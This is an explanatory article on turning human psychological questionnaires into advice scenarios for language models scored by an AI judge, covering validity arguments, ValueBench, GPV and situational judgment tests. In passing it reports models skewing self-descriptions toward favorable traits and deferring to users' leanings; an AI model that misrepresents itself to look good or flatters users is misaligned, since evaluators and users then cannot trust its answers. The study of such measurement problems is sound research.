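# Human Psychological Scales Turned into AI Scenarios Scored by an AI Judge: What Is Measured and How to Validate It

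## From a questionnaire answer to a judge's score: the steps and what each assumes

A psychological scale is a set of statements or questions, called items. Researchers combine a person's answers into one number for an attribute, called a construct, such as empathy or impulsiveness. Researchers have also applied these scales to large language models, the programs behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work, which is named after psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. The review defines a construct in a model as a regular pattern in the model's responses, without claiming that an inner state lies behind the pattern.

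Some researchers now rewrite the items of a human scale as situations that a user might bring to an assistant, instead of asking the model to describe itself. They collect the reply of the assistant under test (the target model) and have a second language model (the judge) score it using a rubric, a set of written instructions and scoring categories. ValueBench, for instance, turned questionnaire items into requests for advice, and STAR turned scales of empathy and impulsiveness into dilemmas. The final score can have the same name as the human scale, but whether it has the same meaning depends on the whole measurement chain, which runs from the construct through the item, scenario, reply and verdict to the total score and its interpretation.

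### How a scale works when people answer it

Suppose a ten-item forgiveness scale includes the item "I find it easy to forgive people who let me down". A respondent marks agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For some items, such as "I hold grudges for a long time", agreement indicates less forgiveness. The researcher subtracts those answers from 6, so that a 2 becomes a 4, and then averages all ten. Reverse-scored items guard against inflated scores from people who agree with everything. Someone who marks 5 on both of these statements gets a 5 and a 1, which average to 3, the midpoint.

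Averaging reduces random errors but not a shared bias. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), which brings measurement theory from the social sciences into computing, illustrates this with a person's height. Each reading $\hat{h}_n$ equals the true height $h$ plus an error $\epsilon_n$. If the errors scatter around zero, the average of many readings approaches $h$. The paper contrasts this with heights reported on dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more. Averaging more of these reports does not remove the exaggeration they share.

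Forgiveness can't be measured directly, so researchers infer it from things they can observe. Their choice of observations is the construct's operationalization, and it can fail to match the construct. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but arrests depend on where police look as well as on what people do.

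Before psychologists trust a scale, they give it to a large sample of people and study the answers. Reliability is how far scores stay the same when someone repeats the measurement or varies its incidental features. Researchers test it by giving the scale again some weeks later, by comparing two differently worded versions, by comparing raters where raters do the scoring, and by checking whether the items go together. The usual figure for that last check is Cronbach's alpha:

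$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to item $i$ across respondents, and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of their total scores. Alpha is near 0 when the items are unrelated and moves towards 1 when the answers to them rise and fall together across respondents.

A reliable scale may still measure the wrong thing. Validity is how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of a score, and the evidence comes in several kinds:

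- Content evidence concerns coverage: whether the ten items include grave wrongs as well as small ones, and partners as well as colleagues.
- Response-process evidence concerns how people arrive at an answer, for example whether they recall actual quarrels or consult a flattering picture of themselves.
- Evidence on internal structure comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for the few dimensions along which answers vary together.
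- Convergent evidence shows that the score goes with other measures of forgiveness, and discriminant evidence that it does not go equally well with measures of something else, such as conflict avoidance.
- Criterion evidence links the score to behavior outside the test, such as whether high scorers do resume contact after a quarrel.
- Evidence on consequences concerns what happens to people when someone acts on the scores.

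To compare groups, researchers also need measurement invariance, which means that the same score reflects the same level of the construct in each group. All of this evidence comes from people who rate themselves, and most of the statistics describe differences between people. A single model at fixed settings has no such differences. Many researchers therefore treat one model as a population and create variation with role-playing instructions or paraphrased items, as Ye and colleagues note, so an alpha from such a study describes variation among prompts.

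### Why researchers moved away from self-report

The simplest adaptation is to paste the item, unchanged, into a prompt with the rating scale underneath. According to Ye and colleagues, this is common practice for structured tests, which have fixed questions and response formats. It often works poorly, because a model may refuse to answer on the ground that it is a program and nobody lets it down. The researcher must then either accept a missing answer or add instructions that demand a number, which changes the test.

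When models do answer, the form of the question can affect the answer as much as its content does. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites work in which changing the label "Case 1" to "(A)" shifted models' moral judgments. Some models favor whichever option is labeled A. In one study in Ye and colleagues' review, answers to political questions looked uniformly random after the researchers corrected for this bias. Other models agree with both an item and its reverse, and so endorse both introversion and extraversion. Lin also cites factor analyses of personality questionnaires in which the main dimension was whether items were scored forward or in reverse, and the traits the questionnaires were written to separate barely showed up.

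Published questionnaires are also likely to be in the training data. A model trained on the items, and perhaps on the scoring key, may reproduce a familiar answer. Another problem is social desirability, the tendency to give the answer that looks good. Ye and colleagues report that models skew towards favorable traits on personality tests, and that some avoid claiming an unfashionable value such as hedonism when asked directly but express it in response to indirect, contextual prompts.

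The review also includes more favorable studies, in which advanced models gave stable personality profiles across settings, with alphas above 0.8 on closed-choice tests. But models with high alphas often did poorly when researchers reworded the test, and a model can be highly consistent because of a fixed answering habit that is unrelated to the trait. Most models in the review are from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations or of similar age, so the size of these effects in current systems is uncertain.

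Structured tests include situational judgment tests, which present a situation and ask which course of action to take or recommend. Researchers also use open-ended conversations, in which the model replies freely, usually to a single message, and agentic simulations, in which it plays a part in an unfolding situation. Ye and colleagues give examples of structured tests for all eight of their families of constructs, of open-ended conversations for seven, and of simulations for six. These examples are representative and don't include counts of studies, so they show how far each format has spread but not its share of the literature. Free replies need a different kind of scoring, and many studies now use a language model for it.

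The main argument for replacing questionnaire answers with free replies is that free replies resemble what assistants normally do. Ye and colleagues find that values measured by forced choice often differ from those that appear in conversations with users. This is a good reason to distrust the questionnaire, but it also means that the questionnaire's validation can't be used to validate the conversational test that replaces it.

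### The forgiveness item, step by step

Like the item, the user's message, the reply and the scores that follow are invented. A researcher first turns "I find it easy to forgive people who let me down" into "Should I forgive someone who let me down?" The statement is about how easily the speaker forgives, while the question is about what another person should do. This rewording assumes that a forgiving respondent recommends forgiveness. Among people, disposition and advice can easily differ: a man who holds grudges may tell his friends to let things go, and a very forgiving woman may worry about a sister who forgives too fast. The reworded item can therefore measure an opinion about good advice instead of the disposition. Expert review could catch the change, but Ye and colleagues observe that researchers rarely evaluate the content of newly written or machine-generated items.

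The researcher next places the question in a user's message: "My friend Dana promised to help me move on Saturday and never turned up. She did the same in March. She has apologized, but I don't feel like writing back. What should I do?" The repeated offense, the apology and the user's reluctance can each change the target model's reply, though the researcher assumes they are only background. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, names the two ways this step can go wrong. Construct-irrelevant variance is a reliable difference in scores that comes from something other than the construct. If the apology makes forgiveness the obviously polite answer, every polite model scores high, and if the message hints that Dana is dangerous, a cautious model scores low. Construct underrepresentation means that the test is too narrow for its construct. Twenty messages about unreliable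 friends would leave out betrayal, and wrongs for which nobody apologizes.

Suppose the target model replies that the user's annoyance makes sense, suggests waiting a day, and recommends telling Dana what her absence cost before deciding about the friendship. To use this reply, the researcher has to assume it is typical of the model. Models normally draw each word from a probability distribution, so a second run might have urged the user to accept the apology. Settings that always pick the most likely word make the reply repeatable but hide this variation. It is also unclear what produced the advice. A trained habit of giving measured advice would lead to much the same reply to a question about debt or diet. Deference to the user would favor saying nothing to Dana, because the user already leans that way.

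The judge then scores the reply on a rubric from 1 (urges the user to end the friendship) to 5 (urges the user to forgive), and gives it a 4. A 3 would also have been defensible because the reply postpones the decision, and a 3 on this rubric could mean either moderate forgiveness or no recommendation. Using the 4 as a measure assumes that the judge applied the rubric's notion of forgiveness, but it might have given the same score for a gentle tone. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language models used as judges often apply their own interpretation of a criterion and conflate separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance.

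The scores average 4.1 over twenty scenarios. Taking this average assumes that all the scenarios measure the same attribute, and that the step from 3 to 4 means as much in a quarrel about a missed move as in one about a stolen inheritance. As in the height example, averaging over more scenarios reduces the effect of the judge's occasional errors, but not of a preference for gentle prose, which raises every score. Deference to the user would also bias the average if all twenty users were reluctant to forgive. Having half the messages come from users who want to make peace could offset this, as reverse-scored items offset a tendency to agree with questionnaire statements.

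Finally, the researcher reports "forgiveness: 4.1 out of 5". This score is the degree to which one judge, using one rubric, read the model's advice as favoring forgiveness in twenty invented quarrels. Jacobs and Wallach warn that people who build computational systems tend to conflate a construct with its operationalization, and a borrowed name makes that easy. Lin recommends cautious labels for the same reason, to avoid the "jingle fallacy" of assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. There is also no agreed reference population for language models, as Ye and colleagues point out, so a model's 4.1 can't be interpreted as a person's would be, by comparison with other people's scores.

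### What the score may support

The 4.1 could still be a good measure of how the model advises people after a quarrel, but a poor measure of anything we would call a forgiving character. Messick, who worked at the Educational Testing Service, wrote that validity "is not a property of the test or assessment as such" but of the meaning of the scores. Scores depend on the items, the respondents and the context of the assessment, and converting a questionnaire into scenarios scored by an AI judge changes all three. Messick also used "score" for any summary of consistent behavior, including ratings of performances and of realistic simulations, so a judge's verdicts must meet the same requirements as questionnaire answers.

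Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this view into a procedure. The researcher writes out the claims and assumptions that lead from test responses to the proposed interpretation or use, then checks whether the argument is complete and each assumption plausible. The argument has four inferences. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to the method, explains that scoring goes from an observation to a score, generalization from that score to performance across the test setting, and extrapolation to performance in the real world. The fourth inference is a decision based on the score. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on the same framework, lists typical evidence: rater training and trials of item wording for scoring, and the sampling plan, internal consistency and agreement between raters for generalization.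 The forgiveness test fits the scheme as follows.

| Inference | Part of the chain | Claim in the example | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Reply to verdict | The 4 records how far the reply favors forgiving Dana | Trained human readers score the same replies; the judge ignores changes of tone |
| Generalization | Verdicts to average | Twenty scenarios, one run each, stand for quarrels of this sort | A sampling plan for scenarios; repeated runs, paraphrases and a second judge |
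| Extrapolation | Average to conduct outside the test | Models with higher averages give real users more forgiving advice | Comparison with advice in actual conversations |
| Decision | Interpretation to action | A developer should prefer the model with the higher average | Effects on users, including those for whom forgiveness is bad advice |

The item is reworded and the scenario written before the model replies, and the primer counts trials of wording as scoring evidence. In a converted scale, these two steps affect more than scoring. Once "I find it easy" has become "Should I", the scenarios are all requests for advice, so even scores that generalize perfectly across such scenarios describe only the advice the model gives. A claim about forgiveness as a disposition needs a separate argument, which the table omits because the example doesn't supply one.

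Evidence for one inference gives little support to the next. Lin separates language models that serve as research tools from models under evaluation. Agreement with human coders or another accepted standard can suffice for a tool, but for a model under evaluation a researcher needs evidence on reliability, internal structure and relations to other measures. In a converted scale, the judge is a tool and the target model is under evaluation. If the judge matches human readers on nineteen replies out of twenty, that agreement is evidence about the judge. Lin calls it a category error to support a claim about a model under evaluation with evidence that fits only a tool.

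To say that the model is more forgiving than the average person, a researcher would also need measurement invariance between the two kinds of respondent. For ratings on an ordered scale, Lin's minimum is threshold invariance, which means that a given level of the construct leads to the same answer category in both. The forgiveness test cannot meet that condition, because the people rated themselves while a judge scored the model's advice. To make the comparison, a researcher could have people write replies to Dana's friend too, and have the same judge score them.

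## ValueBench: questionnaire items turned into requests for advice

*ValueBench* (Ren, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses a method very close to the hypothetical forgiveness test, but on a large scale. It collects 44 psychological inventories and extracts 453 "value dimensions", the attributes that the inventories measure. Some of these are values in the ordinary sense, such as benevolence and security. Others are personality traits, beliefs about society or styles of thinking, and a few are states such as anxiety. Nine of the inventories supply names of values without items, so *ValueBench* scores models on fewer than 453 dimensions.

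### The pipeline

The researchers rewrote every item as a first-person statement and recorded whether agreement supports or opposes the value. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, then turned each statement into a yes-or-no question. The researchers instructed it to write a natural question from "a confused person who is seeking advice", worded so that "yes" means agreeing with the original statement. In one example from the prompt, "I dislike unpredictable situations" becomes "Should I dislike unpredictable situations?"

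Six models, all now several generations old, answered the questions in free text of at most 50 words: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. Each model always picked the most likely next word, so its answers were repeatable. GPT-4 Turbo then read each question and answer, wrote a short explanation, and rated the answer from 0 ("no") to 10 ("yes"). A model's score for a value is the average over that value's items.

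The judge in this design never receives the name of the value, so it can't substitute its own idea of, say, security for the inventory's. But as a result, only the rewritten question connects the score to the value.

Ren and colleagues chose advice over self-ratings because advice affects users, while a model's rating of itself gives them nothing to act on. People use assistants as tutors, therapists and companions, and some of them, including children and patients, may ask "Should I do this?" and act on the reply. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) supports the premise that people seek advice from assistants, citing practical guidance as the most common use of ChatGPT. But many of the rewritten questions are ones few people would ask an assistant, such as whether they should dislike unpredictable situations.

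### What happens to one item

Ren and colleagues give "I enjoy having a clear structured mode of life" as an example of a normal questionnaire item, but they don't print its rewritten form. Judging by their other examples, it could become "Should I enjoy having a clear structured mode of life?" or "Will a clear structured mode of life be enjoyable for me?" The first question is about what the person ought to feel, while the second calls for a prediction. A model could easily answer yes to the second, because many people like a routine, but hedge on the first, because a yes would tell someone what to enjoy.

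As in the forgiveness test, the rewording replaces self-description with advice to someone else. This matters most for items about unpleasant feelings. Another example in the prompt is "Should I feel uncomfortable when someone's meaning or intentions are unclear to me?" A kind assistant will probably tell the person not to worry, whatever its own attitude to ambiguity. Ren and colleagues conclude from low scores on such scales that the models accept ambiguity and uncertainty. A habit of reassurance would explain the scores equally well, since all six models also scored below 5 on anxiety disorder, perceived stress and personal distress.

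A high score also means something different. On the questionnaire, "strongly agree" means the person enjoys structure a lot, while a 10 in ValueBench means the answer was an unqualified yes. Suppose one model replies "Yes, structure reduces stress" and another replies "Yes, structure can transform your life, but leave some room for spontaneity". The second is more enthusiastic, but its reservation may lower its rating to 7 or 8.

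The rewording can remove any measure of how important something is. The prompt turns "It is important to have sufficient time for your personal or home life" into "Should I have sufficient time for my personal or home life?", and hardly any assistant would say no. In one inventory, all six models scored exactly 10 on concern for the environment and on scientific understanding, so these scores don't distinguish the models.

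Finally, a person filling in the questionnaire can think about their own life, which might include irregular shifts or a new baby, while the model has only one sentence from a stranger. Good advice about structure depends on whether the stranger's days are chaotic or already too rigid. Without that information, the model can only offer a general opinion. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced STAR, objects to "generic, context-free" questions for this reason.

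### Reverse scoring and the meaning of a 5

ValueBench reverse-scores an item that opposes the value being measured by subtracting the judge's rating from 10. On an invented three-question scale for order, the judge gives an 8 for the reply to "Should I have a structured life?", a 6 for "Will a routine help me?" and a 2 for "Should I leave my days unplanned?" The last question opposes order, so the 2 becomes 10 − 2 = 8, and the average is (8 + 6 + 8) / 3 = 7.3 instead of 5.3.

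The 2 might come from this reply: "No, completely unplanned days can become stressful. A few fixed points are enough." The reply advises against chaos but recommends very little order. After the reversal, it still counts as much as an 8 for a reply that recommends a structured life. Any evidence from people that the reversed items measure the same value as the others applies only to the original statements.

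In ValueBench, for example, Ren and colleagues suggest that a self-harm scale can show how far a model prioritizes self-preservation. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.14 on self-harm, which would become 9.86 if reversed to measure self-preservation. But we would expect any responsible assistant to advise against self-harm. We can't infer from this score what the model would say to someone who wants to give a kidney to a sister, where self-preservation competes with something else.

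The middle of the scale is harder to interpret than the ends, because the judge's instructions define only 0 and 10. Any of these replies to the question about a structured life could reasonably get a 5:

- "Aim for a mix of structure and spontaneity." The model recommends a balance.
- "It depends on your job and your temperament." The model would recommend different things to different people.
- "I can't make that choice for you." The model declines to advise.

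Reverse scoring leaves a 5 unchanged, so a model that declined every question could get a 5 on every value and look moderate. A model that said yes to everything would also get a 5 on any scale with equal numbers of forward and reversed items, but a 10 on a scale with only forward items. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to look at the individual ratings and count refusals separately.

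### The evidence for the scores

To check the judge, Ren and colleagues randomly drew 100 pairs of answers to the same item, excluding pairs with equal ratings. A master's student in sociology then compared the two answers in each pair. The student and GPT-4 Turbo agreed in 80.0% of cases. Guessing would give about 50%, so the judge's ratings do reflect which way an answer leans. With only 100 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 87%.

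Agreement on the order of two answers doesn't show that the scores themselves are accurate. If the judge rated most answers two points too high, the order within most pairs would stay the same, but a 4 would become a 6 and cross the midpoint. ValueBench also left out ties, which removed pairs that the judge scored equally but a human reader might not have, such as a balanced answer and a refusal. Only one person did the comparison, so we don't know how often two people would agree, and can't tell whether 80% is close to the best achievable agreement or well below it.

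This check covers only the last step of the pipeline. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that using models to rewrite items and rate answers may introduce noise and bias, but report no similar check of the rewritten questions.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions, answered them alongside the other five models, and judged all the answers. Rating the direction of an answer rather than its quality gives a judge less opportunity to favor its own work. But if GPT-4 Turbo interprets a phrase in an unusual way, it will probably do so in all three roles, and will then find its own answers easier to interpret than those of other models. The 80% figure combines all the models, so we can't tell from it whether this happened.

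The other main evidence is that similar inventories gave similar profiles. Two versions of a scale for the need for closure (the wish for a definite answer) cover the same values with different items. For preference for order, GPT-4 Turbo scored 8.0 on one version and 6.7 on the other. For discomfort with ambiguity, it scored 3.25 and 3.67. These scores, at least, don't seem to depend much on the particular items. But the same model wrote both sets of questions and judged both sets of answers, and a habit of reassuring people would affect both scales alike.

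Other comparisons in the full results are less favorable. The six models scored between 1.25 and 3.0 for uncertainty avoidance on Geert Hofstede's questionnaire, and Ren and colleagues cite these low scores as a sign of consistency. But the same models scored between 4.29 and 5.41 on a separate uncertainty avoidance inventory. Mistral 7B scored 0.0 for extraversion on one personality inventory and 6.4 on another. The first personality inventory produced only whole-number scores, which suggests that it had one item per trait.

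### Scoring the values expressed in a text

Some of the same researchers soon proposed another way to score free text. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, call it Generative Psychometrics for Values, or GPV. One model breaks a text into "perceptions", which are short, self-contained statements of what the writer cares about. A second model, which the researchers trained for this purpose from Meta's Llama 3 8B, estimates whether a perception is relevant to a value and whether it supports or opposes it. The score of a perception is

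$$w = p(\text{support}) - p(\text{oppose})$$

and runs from −1 to 1. The value stays unmeasured if the probability of relevance is 0.5 or less, or if the model can't classify the perception as support or opposition without more context. GPV then averages the scores that remain.

Suppose a reply contains the perceptions "Routine keeps stress down" and "Spontaneity makes life richer". For the value of order, the first might have probabilities of 0.85 for support and 0.05 for opposition, for a score of 0.80. The second might have 0.10 and 0.70, for a score of −0.60. The average is 0.10, close to neutral. A refusal contains no relevant perception and should get no score from GPV, whereas ValueBench could give both the mixed reply and the refusal a 5. "It depends" would probably get no GPV score either, so a GPV average covers only the replies in which the model took a side.

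Ye, Xie and colleagues compared GPV with ValueBench and with ordinary self-report on 17 models. For GPV, GPT-4o wrote five new questions for each value, often with a trade-off, such as whether to plan a large event in detail or adapt as things happen. Because both the questions and the scoring differ, a better result can't be credited to either alone.

One test used the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged ten basic values in a circle. Neighbors such as self-direction and stimulation are compatible, and values on opposite sides, such as power and benevolence, conflict. If models resemble people in this respect, neighbors should correlate positively across models and opposites negatively. With self-report and ValueBench, nearly all the correlations were positive. Ye, Xie and colleagues attribute this to response bias, meaning that some models give more supportive answers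 to everything. Adjusting for each model's general level did not produce the circular pattern. GPV's results came closer to it. Across four pairs of related values from different inventories, the average correlation was 0.57 with GPV, 0.21 with self-report and −0.01 with ValueBench. ValueBench had the highest correlation on one of these pairs, concern for others and benevolence, with 0.79 against 0.38 for GPV.

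These results are clearer evidence against ValueBench than for GPV. The researchers trained GPV's scoring model partly on ValueBench's items, and they acknowledge that it may have learned how values relate to one another and used this to produce more coherent scores. The scorer could therefore produce the circle even if the tested models' answers had no such structure. The test also depends on the assumption that a valid measure of models should reproduce a pattern found in people.

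In another test, a simple classifier used the value scores to predict which of two models was safer according to SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark. It was right 85.6% of the time with GPV, 67.8% with ValueBench and 56.7% with self-report, where guessing gives 50%. This is criterion evidence of a sort, but GPV had an advantage because its scores came from answers to 100 prompts from SALAD-Bench's data, while the other two methods used their own questions. Each test set had only four models, or six pairs, and the figures are for the set of values that predicted best. With Schwartz's values alone, GPV reached 73%.

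Ye, Xie and colleagues also applied GPV to 791 blogs by people and compared its scores with those from an established dictionary method, which counts words associated with each value. For each of the four broad groups of values, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09. The researchers argue that the dictionary method often scores a text wrongly, for example by counting "money" as a sign that the writer values power. That may be true, but then the dictionary method can't provide much support for GPV either.

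The researchers ran ValueBench again for the comparison, so GPT-4 Turbo has two sets of ValueBench scores. The table shows both next to the model's scores from the other methods.

| Value | Self-report (0 to 1) | ValueBench, first run (0 to 10) | ValueBench, second run (0 to 10) | GPV (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for order and structure | 0.75 | 8.0 | 7.75 | 0.35 |
| Preference for predictability | 0.67 | 3.5 | 5.75 | −0.16 |
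| Decisiveness | 0.58 | 5.75 | 6.0 | 0.58 |
| Discomfort with ambiguity | 0.67 | 3.25 | 6.25 | −0.13 |
| Closed-mindedness | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.60 | 1.5 | 5.75 | 0.34 |

All the methods put order above the midpoint of their scale and closed-mindedness below it. But on discomfort with ambiguity and uncertainty avoidance, GPT-4 Turbo falls on opposite sides of the midpoint in the two runs of ValueBench. The first run suggests that it accepts uncertainty, and the second that it mildly recommends avoiding it. Ye, Xie and colleagues don't discuss the difference. OpenAI may have updated the model, or the questions or the judge may have changed between the runs. Scores for widely approved values changed much less, with self-direction at 10.0 and security at 9.4 in both runs.

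### Questions in which values conflict

A model can endorse security, hedonism and tradition in turn, because each question in ValueBench stands alone and endorsing one value doesn't require giving up another. Several later benchmarks make the model choose. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), the prompt requires a binding choice between two options and forbids compromise. This removes ambiguous middle answers, but it also rules out an answer that assistants might normally give. The judge then gives each of Schwartz's ten values two scores, one for similarity and one for valence, whereas ValueBench uses a single scale from no to yes. *D2VBench* (2026) adds context. Its instructions for writing dilemmas require a narrator with a specified identity and describe obstacles such as family ties or lack of money.

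*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026), whose team overlaps with that of ValueBench, classes the older benchmark as "survey-based" and tests actions instead of advice. In each of its 4,335 tasks, an AI agent must act in a simulated software environment where two values conflict, and the task description doesn't mention the conflict. Psychologists reviewed every task and rubric. The judge scores each value separately as 0, 1 or 2, using a rubric that describes the observable behavior for each score. An agent that finds a compromise could therefore score 1 on both values and an agent that does nothing could score 0 on both, whereas comparable replies in ValueBench might both get a 5. When Dong and colleagues gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, the two formats produced markedly different value profiles. A model's score for advice may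 therefore poorly predict what it does when it acts for a user.

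## Personality scales turned into situational tests for people

A surprising ValueBench score could come from the rewritten question, from the model that answered it or from the model that judged the answer. Psychologists can rule out both models by giving people a situational judgment test (SJT) and scoring it with a fixed key. If the same people also fill in a questionnaire on the same trait, any difference between their two scores comes from the tests or from chance. Psychologists have used SJTs for decades and still disagree about what the tests measure.

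### A personality test written by GPT-4

In *Automatic item generation for personality situational judgment tests with large language models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 write a situational judgment test in Chinese, which 443 people then took. The test covers one narrow trait, or facet, from each of the Big Five, the broad dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality. The facets are self-consciousness, gregariousness, openness to ideas, compliance (a facet of agreeableness) and self-discipline. Each has eight items, which the researchers did not edit or select from.

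For example, in an older item by a German team, you are giving a presentation when two colleagues start laughing and whispering. The possible answers are to check your clothes, lose your train of thought, carry on, or stop and ask whether something was unclear. Either of the first two earns a point for self-consciousness, and the others earn nothing.

The same 443 people also completed the matching parts of the NEO-PI-R, an established Big Five questionnaire, rating eight statements per facet from 1 to 5. Two weeks later, 80 of them retook the SJT. The first four columns of figures below are from the study, and the last is a correction of the fourth.

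| Facet | Alpha, questionnaire | Alpha, SJT | SJT, correlation with retest | Correlation of SJT and questionnaire | Same, corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consciousness | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Gregariousness | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Openness to ideas | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Compliance | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Self-discipline | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

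The SJT and the questionnaire rank people in a fairly similar order for self-consciousness and gregariousness. The agreement is weaker for compliance, where the correlation of 0.36 means that the two tests share only about 13% of their variance. The compliance SJT correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.39, with the questionnaire's scores for gregariousness and for openness to ideas than with its compliance score.

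Some of this weakness is noise, because an unreliable test can't correlate strongly with anything. A standard correction estimates what the correlation would be if both tests were perfectly reliable:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

Here $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two tests, for which the table uses their alphas. For compliance, 0.36 divided by the square root of 0.57 × 0.58 gives 0.63, about the same as for openness and self-discipline. The two correlations of 0.39 rise to only about 0.55. So the compliance SJT probably measures compliance more than sociability, but its eight noisy items measure an individual's compliance poorly. Even at 0.63, most of the variance in one test would be unrelated to the other.

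GPT-4 wrote the situational judgment test (SJT) from definitions of the facets rather than converting the questionnaire's items one by one, so the two tests differ in content as well as format. Whether a model or a person writes the test seems to matter less. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study of gregariousness in which an SJT written by GPT-3.5 correlated at 0.64 with self-reports, and one written by people correlated at 0.69.

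A scenario also brings in social norms that a general statement can leave out. Li and colleagues found this when they translated the German team's self-consciousness items into Chinese. In one item, a guest at a birthday party suggests that you give a short speech. Two of the response options are refusals, which are meant to indicate self-consciousness. All seven expert raters rejected the item because in China refusing such a request can be more awkward than giving the speech, so a very self-conscious person might give the speech and score zero. The researchers kept only ten of the 21 translated items for their culturally adapted set.

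### Two readings of the weaker correlations

Of the 443 people, 130 were students who also filled in questionnaires on well-being, depression, game addiction, aggression and the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism. NEO-PI-R scores usually correlated more strongly with these than SJT scores did. Self-discipline on the NEO-PI-R correlated at −0.47 with game addiction and 0.37 with well-being, compared with −0.28 and −0.04 on the SJT. Compliance correlated with aggression at −0.50 on the NEO-PI-R and −0.16 on the SJT. Among the exceptions, compliance correlated more strongly with depression on the SJT (−0.28) than on the NEO-PI-R (−0.17).

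Li and colleagues argue that these results needn't count against the SJT. The NEO-PI-R and the outside measures are all questionnaires with rating scales, so a person's habits in using such scales can raise the correlations between them. They also suggest that the two formats depend on partly different psychological processes. A questionnaire records how people describe themselves in general, while an SJT records a choice in a particular situation, which may depend on knowing when a trait is useful.

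The SJT may also just measure the traits less well than the questionnaire does. Its alpha for self-discipline is consistent with this, at 0.61 against 0.89 for the questionnaire, as are the correlations between single compliance items and the total score, which were only 0.17 to 0.33. In a separate part of the study, seven doctoral students rated 200 new items written by ChatGPT-5. The compliance items scored lowest on whether the situation was needed to reveal the trait, which is also consistent with weaker measurement, although the differences between facets were not statistically significant.

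Noise can't explain all of the SJT's weaker correlations, though. On self-consciousness, the SJT was as reliable as the questionnaire, yet its correlation with well-being was only −0.07, compared with −0.35 for the questionnaire. People in a low mood may rate themselves harshly on every questionnaire, which would inflate the questionnaire's correlation. Or the questionnaire may capture a lasting unhappiness that the SJT misses when it asks people to choose between four reactions to whispering colleagues. The study can't separate these explanations because all its outside measures are self-ratings. Li and colleagues call for research with behavioral outcomes. For instance, recorded hours of gaming would be a fairer test of the self-discipline scores than a questionnaire about gaming.

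### The dispute over what SJTs measure

Situational judgment tests (SJTs) date back to the 1920s, but their modern history began in 1990, when Stephan Motowidlo and two colleagues developed one as a written supplement to job interviews. According to *Situational Judgment Tests* (Lievens and Motowidlo, 2015), it was designed to predict job performance, not to measure any particular construct. The reasoning was that written situations simulate the job inexpensively, and that people's choices in them resemble their later behavior.

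Situational judgment tests (SJTs) predict job performance to some extent. In two meta-analyses, Michael McDaniel and colleagues estimated the correlation at 0.34 in 2001 and 0.26 in 2007, after statistical corrections. The 2007 analysis also found that SJTs explain 1% to 2% of the variance in performance beyond what tests of cognitive ability and the Big Five explain. But one critic called SJTs "psychometric alchemy", and these correlations don't show which attribute the tests measure.

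Lievens and Motowidlo propose that most SJTs measure general domain knowledge, meaning knowledge of how useful it is to express a certain trait. For example, an abrupt shop assistant who has learned that patience calms angry customers can pick the patient response on a test. Others hold that SJTs measure personality traits because their scores correlate with traits, but Lievens and Motowidlo argue that these correlations are too low to support that claim.

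Their theory also explains why the scores correlate with traits. People differ in how much weight they give a trait when they judge whether an action will work, and Motowidlo calls this weight an implicit trait policy. Agreeable people tend to believe that agreeable behavior works, so they pick agreeable options more often. In a 2006 study, self-rated agreeableness and extraversion each correlated with the weight people gave that trait, but self-rated conscientiousness did not. In later studies, people who judged helpful actions to be more effective also behaved more helpfully in role-plays. So knowledge about which actions work is related to behavior, even though it isn't a trait.

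Others have suggested that SJTs measure common sense. This view is not sharply different from the domain knowledge view, because both attribute a high score to knowing what works. Lievens and Motowidlo also concede in a footnote that domain knowledge, as they define it, resembles social desirability, in that a person knows which action is "desirable". Social desirability was one of the problems that led researchers to look for alternatives to self-report for language models.

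If general knowledge is enough, people should be able to answer many items correctly without reading the situation. *How “Situational” Is Judgment in Situational Judgment Tests?* (Krumm, Lievens and colleagues, 2015) tested this by removing the situations. In the study, 436 people took a commercial teamwork test with 35 items, and some of them saw only the four answer options for each item. This group averaged 17.7 correct answers, compared with 20.6 for the people who saw the full test. Guessing would give about nine.

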